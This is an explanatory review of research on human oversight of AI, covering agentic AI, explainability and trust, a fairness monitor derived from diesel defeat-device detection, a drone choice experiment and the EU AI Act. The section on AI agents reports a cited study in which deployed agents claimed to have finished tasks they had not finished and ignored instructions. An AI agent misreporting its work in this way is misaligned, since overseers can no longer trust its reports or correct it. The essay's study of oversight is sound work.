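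Faas and colleagues conclude that their design advice fits the four conditions and adds practical detail. Their results also show a problem that the conditions make easy to overlook. The participants knew the subject and took the task seriously, and some would even have finished it in their free time, but they did the wrong job. This can count as a lack of epistemic access, which includes knowing what to do, but a company would miss it if it checked only whether its recruiter understands the AI system. The study was small and did not measure how many errors people caught, so it can't show whether the proposed interfaces improve oversight.

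Like the Dagstuhl working group, Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by its results, calling it effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. Their framework also spreads the work over several layers. One person may correct single outputs as they appear, while others look for patterns over weeks and have the system retrained. The hiring example needs these layers because a recruiter who sees one application at a time may find each low score defensible and never notice that most of the rejected applicants are mothers. The 2024 conditions describe one oversight person at a time, and to meet them, a company would have to ask who has the knowledge and power to deal with each risk.

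Saarland University also lists a 2024 paper that Sterz wrote alone, *Effective Human Intervention in AI and Beyond: A High-Level Framework*. Its title suggests a wider subject than AI oversight. The joint paper had already described its definition of effectiveness as broad enough to cover many other roles in developing and using AI.

### AI agents

Now suppose the company replaces its scoring system with an AI agent that searches for candidates, writes to them, schedules interviews and rejects people, all without asking anyone. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that a person can't supervise such a system only by reacting to it. A recruiter who approves every step saves hardly any work, and one who reviews only the overall pattern sees the harm after it has happened. Their example is an agent that manages a research-group leader's correspondence.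 It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week the refusals fall disproportionately on students who need supervision.

They propose that people also exercise oversight before the agent acts. The person in charge writes a "normative agenda", which sets out the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it must weigh and the situations in which it must hand over to a human. After the agent acts, the person inspects what it did and revises the agenda. This idea comes from an earlier extended abstract that Sterz co-wrote.

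The four conditions can cover this case, because none of them requires the oversight person to act at a particular time. The 2024 paper counted adjusting a system's parameters as a form of influence. Causal power would mean that the agenda constrains the agent. If the recruiter writes that career gaps must not count against anyone and the agent still rejects people for them, that rule gives the recruiter no causal power. Epistemic access would mean foreseeing the main kinds of harm and having records that a person can read. It is much harder to achieve here, since the recruiter has to know enough in advance. The recruiter would also need self-control to keep up regular inspections, and fitting intentions to write an agenda that does more than satisfy the regulator.

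Under the 2024 definition, someone who lacks sufficient knowledge is not responsible at all. Baum and colleagues, however, hold that the person who set the agenda must answer for harm within their role even if nobody could have foreseen it, because that person had an earlier chance to take precautions. By "answer for" they mean that the person owes those affected an explanation, which they treat as a form of moral responsibility that need not involve blame. Baum and Langer co-wrote both papers, and the two can be consistent only if "responsibility" has a narrower meaning in the 2024 definition.

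Current technology may be the bigger obstacle, because even a recruiter with perfect self-control and the best intentions could not make up for an agent that ignores its instructions and misreports what it has done. Baum and colleagues cite a study in which some deployed agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. They think current systems probably don't meet their proposal's requirements, which include records that people can inspect and agendas that people can reliably update. If so, they argue, companies should postpone using high-risk agents.

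## Papers on explainability, trust, fairness and the AI Act

According to the 2024 oversight paper, a recruiter who oversees a hiring system must know enough about it and have real power over it. The paper says less about how a company can give the recruiter that knowledge or power. Several of Sterz's other joint papers address parts of this problem.

### Trust and explanations

Sterz co-wrote two papers for workshops at a 2021 conference on requirements engineering, the part of software development in which people decide what a system must do and how well. In *Towards Perspicuity Requirements*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2021) argue that explainability and the other properties covered by perspicuity form a distinct class of requirements, which engineers have legal, societal and moral reasons to demand. A company that orders a hiring system could then require that recruiters can find out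 why the system rejected an applicant, just as the company requires a certain speed. But while speed is easy to measure, the company would still need a way to test whether its recruiters understand the explanations.

The other 2021 paper, *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, with Kästner as first author, is about whether engineers should add explanations to a system to make people trust it. According to a later survey, *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), Kästner and the co-authors named the common assumption that explanations make people trust a system the "explainability-trust hypothesis". Experiments had given mixed results, possibly because an explanation can reveal a problem the user would otherwise have missed.

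Suppose the hiring system starts to explain its scores, and the recruiter sees that it deducts points for career gaps. The recruiter rightly trusts it less. A company whose goal was trust would then have a reason to replace the explanation with a vaguer one, even though the explanation lets someone remove the deduction and make the system more trustworthy. This is a good reason to follow the paper's advice and engineer for trustworthiness. Trust still matters, since a good system is useless if nobody relies on it, but it should be based on the system's trustworthiness.

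The argument works only if the explanations are accurate. A false but reassuring explanation increases trust without making the system better. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023), a review of research on AI ethics and trust, found that the papers it covered rarely discussed whether explanations were accurate or reliable. It also found no clear evidence on when explanations contribute to trust, or which kinds help which people.

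A recruiter using a trustworthy system still has to recognise that it is trustworthy. According to the Trustworthiness Assessment Model, which Nadine Schlicker, Baum, Sterz and three others published in 2025, people can't observe trustworthiness directly, so they infer it from cues. The accuracy of their judgement depends on the cues being relevant and available, and on people noticing them and using them correctly.

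A polished interface is easy to notice but a poor guide to whether the scores are fair. The error rate for parents would be much better, but the provider may not publish it. Even if it does, the recruiter may never find the rate in the manual, or may not realise that it is high. People also adopt each other's judgements, so a recruiter may trust the system mainly because the head of the department does. The model is theoretical. A designer can use it to see where a judgement might go wrong, but would need experiments to find out which cues recruiters rely on.

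### A monitor for unfair scores

*Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (Biewer, Baum and colleagues, 2023) proposes a program that warns people overseeing an AI system when it has scored two similar people very differently. Sterz, Baum and Sebastian Biewer were the three corresponding authors. The journal version appeared in 2024.

The idea comes from Hermanns's group's work on the diesel emissions scandal. Carmakers had installed software that recognised the official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during that test. This is an example of "software doping", hidden functions that work against the user's interest. One way to detect it is to drive almost the same route as in the official test and check whether a small change in speed makes emissions rise sharply. The monitor similarly changes an applicant's data slightly and checks whether the score changes a lot.

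It works as follows:

1. The hiring system scores a real applicant.
2. The monitor invents a similar applicant by changing some of the data, and the system scores this one too.
3. The monitor measures how much the two applicants differ, and calculates the largest gap in scores that is acceptable for people who differ that much.
4. It subtracts the actual gap from this limit. A negative result counts as unfair.
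5. It keeps changing the invented applicant to find a lower result. It sometimes accepts a worse candidate along the way, so that the search doesn't get stuck.
6. When the time runs out, the recruiter sees the real applicant's score, a fairness score based on the lowest result, and the invented applicant who produced it.

Formally, a system P treats a real applicant *a* fairly if, for every possible applicant *s*,

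d_out(P(a), P(s)) ≤ f(d_in(a, s))

Here d_in is the difference between the two applicants, d_out is the difference between their scores, and f gives the largest acceptable difference in scores. The monitor uses invented applicants because a comparison among real ones would expose the unfair treatment of one applicant only if someone suitably similar had happened to apply.

Biewer and co-authors illustrate this with a made-up hiring system that combines five marks between 0 and 1 into an overall score. One applicant, John, has 0.5 for education, experience, personality and mental ability, and 0.20 for skills. The monitor compares him with Synthia under one version of the system and with Synclair under another. Both differ from John only in their skill marks. The last two rows of the table follow from the paper's formula for f.

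| | John and Synthia, original system | John and Synclair, modified system |
|---|---|---|
| Skill marks | 0.20 and 0.19 | 0.20 and 0.13 |
| Overall scores | 0.53 and 0.50 | 0.67 and 0.49 |
| Difference between applicants | 0.0045 | 0.0313 |
| Gap in scores | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Largest acceptable gap | 0.037 | 0.126 |
| Limit minus gap | 0.007 (fair) | −0.054 (unfair) |

An older definition by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues can't separate these cases. It sets the limit at a fixed multiple of the difference between the applicants. The multiple must be at least 6.7 to permit the small gap between John and Synthia, but this would also permit a gap of 0.21 between John and Synclair. Biewer and colleagues therefore use a smaller multiple for larger differences.

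In their example of f, the acceptable gap is 0.081 at a difference of 0.01 but drops to about 0.041 just above that, so people who differ more must receive more similar scores. They offer this f only as an illustration, and a real one should presumably never fall as the difference grows.

The recruiter still has to decide what to do about a flag. In a second invented example, a university employee called Unica oversees the scores of 4,096 applicants to a PhD programme, and the monitor flags three. One of them, Alexa, is about to be rejected. A hypothetical applicant who differs from her only in having attended the university ranked just below hers scores high enough to stay in. Unica finds out that most students at Alexa's university are people of colour, so Alexa's lower score may be due to racial discrimination. Another flagged applicant has an average score despite a test result of 13%,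 and Unica rejects him. In both cases the monitor finds an inconsistency, and Unica has to work out which of the two scores is wrong.

In *Taming the AI Monster* (2024), Baum, Biewer and colleagues present the same method to software verification researchers, with less of the mathematics. They acknowledge that the paper contains little original work. It is the better place to start for readers interested in oversight rather than cars.

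The only reported test results are for cars. The team recorded six drives in two Audi A6 diesels, registered in 2020 and 2021, and used the data to predict emissions on other routes. For the 2020 car, the search found a variation on the official test with predicted nitrogen oxide emissions of 182 mg/km. This was 8 over the limit of 174, which the team set by adding an allowed rise of 88 to its estimate of 86 for the official test. For the 2021 car, the highest prediction in 100 runs of the search was 11 mg/km, against a limit of 49. The team did not check these predictions by driving the routes.

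There are no such results for hiring or admissions. Biewer and colleagues called their fairness example a toy and planned studies in which people make hiring decisions with and without the monitor. We don't know whether the monitor helps recruiters, or whether they would treat every unflagged score as fair. That would be a mistake, because its search can run out of time before it finds an unfair case.

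A bigger problem is that the monitor detects only inconsistent treatment. If the system underrates everyone with a career gap to the same degree, an applicant with a gap will score about the same as an invented applicant with a similar gap. The monitor can catch this only if it also compares the applicant with someone who has no gap and its measure of difference rates the two as nearly alike. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand how much a career gap should count, which is the moral question the recruiter was supposed to watch over. The monitor also does not check its input, so it will miss unfairness introduced earlier, for example by a program that turned a career gap into a low experience mark.

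A check on groups could show that the system rejects mothers more often than other applicants. Biewer and the co-authors suggest doing this by collecting the monitor's results over time. In *FairMon*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues describe a separate tool from Saarbrücken that monitors groups directly. They tried it on the Google Play Store's records for December 2025 and found that software made over 90% of the moderation decisions on Italian and English content throughout the month. For German content the share often fell below 80%, but it came close to 100% at weekends. The tool can show a recruiter that such a difference between groups exists, but not which applicants to reconsider.

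### Restricting the overseer's choices

A company could also try to prevent mistakes by having the AI system remove the options it rates as bad. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs et al., 2024), which Sterz co-wrote, tests how this affects the people in charge. The researchers recruited 280 people online and analysed the data of 274, excluding four who did not want their data used and two with technical problems.

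Each participant watched ten 40-second videos of a drone flying by itself. Towards the end of each video the drone got into trouble, for instance because of strong wind or a low battery. The participant then had up to seven seconds to choose an action, such as flying higher or landing. The screen always showed six actions, but a simulated AI left one, two, four or all six selectable, depending on the participant's group. In the first nine videos exactly one action saved the drone, and the AI always left it selectable. In the tenth no action could save the drone, and the researchers left this video out when they calculated accuracy.

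Participants with one option made better and faster decisions than each of the other groups, but also felt less autonomous (p < .001 for every comparison). They found the task less meaningful than participants with two options (p = .02) or six (p = .001) did. The number of options did not significantly affect enjoyment of the task, the study's measure of motivation.

The differences between the groups' ratings grew during the experiment. According to the researchers' statistical model, after the first video people with six options rated their autonomy 0.45 points higher on a seven-point scale than people with one option, and after the ninth 0.88 points higher. For meaningfulness, the difference rose from 0.31 to 0.71. The trend was less steady for people with two options, whose lead in autonomy was larger after the fifth video than after the ninth.

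The accuracy result is not very informative, because people with one option could go wrong only by failing to click. They had very little causal power, since the only difference they could make was to let the drone crash. A company could get the same accuracy by letting the AI act without an overseer. Faas and colleagues ask why a company would employ such people, and answer that it may do so because the AI Act requires human oversight.

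Among participants with at least two options, each additional point of perceived autonomy was associated with about five percentage points more correct decisions. People who had just saved a drone were probably more likely to say they could decide independently how to prevent crashes, because participants filled in the questionnaire after learning whether the drone had crashed. The authors accept that perceived autonomy and correct decisions may each influence the other.

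I would worry more about another finding, which is that two options seem to be enough to make people feel autonomous.

The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly in this respect. Faas and colleagues warn that a company could exploit this by offering choices that hardly matter. Its overseers would feel in charge but have only the "pseudo-options" that the oversight paper describes.

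The study's main limitation is that the AI was never wrong when a correct action existed. Oversight matters most when the system removes the right option, and the experiment did not include that case. The participants were also not trained overseers and worked with the system for only about ten minutes.

### A guide to the AI Act for programmers

The AI Act has 113 articles and 13 annexes and fills 144 pages. In *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues, 2024), three computer scientists, including Sterz, and two lawyers ask what a programmer needs to know about the Act and turn it into a flowchart of yes/no questions. The table applies the main questions to two programs that Hermanns contrasted in a university press release, *What does the EU's recent AI Act mean in practice?* (Meyer zu Tittingdorf, 2024).

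| Question | Applicant-screening tool | Opponent in a computer game |
|---|---|---|
| Is it AI under the Act? | Yes, if it learned from data how to score people | Yes, if it learned from data how to play |
| Does the Act cover its use? | Yes, if it is on the EU market or its output is used there | Yes, on the same terms |
| Is it a prohibited system? | No, unless it does something banned, such as inferring emotions at work | No, unless it does something banned, such as harmful manipulation |
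| Is it high-risk? | Yes, because the Act lists recruitment | No |
| Must it identify itself as AI? | Only if it deals directly with applicants and this isn't obvious | Only if players could take it for a person |

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT. Their makers must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of models that pose "systemic risks" have further duties.

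The game developer has little left to do at this point. The provider of the screening tool must manage risks, use suitable training data, write technical documentation, keep automatic logs, inform the deployer, make human oversight possible, and ensure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In most cases the provider checks its own compliance, and it must keep monitoring the tool after the sale. Sterz compared the logs to the black box in an aircraft. Saarland University's publication list includes a related paper that Sterz co-wrote, *Traceability and Accountability by Construction* (2024). Its title suggests that it is about building such records into a system from the start.

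Sterz said in the press release that most developers and users "won't really notice much of a difference". That is fair for games and spam filters, but the press release oversimplifies in places. It gives the impression that the Act bans all use of facial recognition to interpret emotions. According to the paper, the Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, and generally classes it as high-risk elsewhere.

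The duties are hardest to meet for a company that builds on someone else's model. The paper's example is AutoRa, an invented program that ranks university applicants by asking a general-purpose language model to compare them in pairs. AutoRa's provider must examine the training data for bias, but the model's maker can withhold details as trade secrets. Fine-tuning the model on the university's own past decisions doesn't solve this, because it is hard to tell what the model has kept from its earlier training. Hermanns and colleagues acknowledge that lighter duties for such providers would have protected applicants less.

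The flowchart is least reliable at its first question. The paper interprets the Act as covering systems that infer *how* to produce their outputs, and as excluding those that only follow rules written by people. On this reading, a learned system that has picked up a bias against career gaps would be high-risk. A program with the handwritten rule "reject anyone with a career gap of over a year" would fall outside the Act, even though it might harm more mothers. Anti-discrimination law would still apply to it. The paper says that some legal scholars want the Act to reach further and that the boundary will probably remain controversial.

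Parts of the paper's timetable have already taken effect. The bans have applied since February 2025, and the duties for makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The paper gives August 2026 as the expected date for most other duties to become binding, but the Commission's proposed postponement put that date in doubt for high-risk systems. A programmer can still use the flowchart to find out which duties apply to a screening tool, but not when they take effect.
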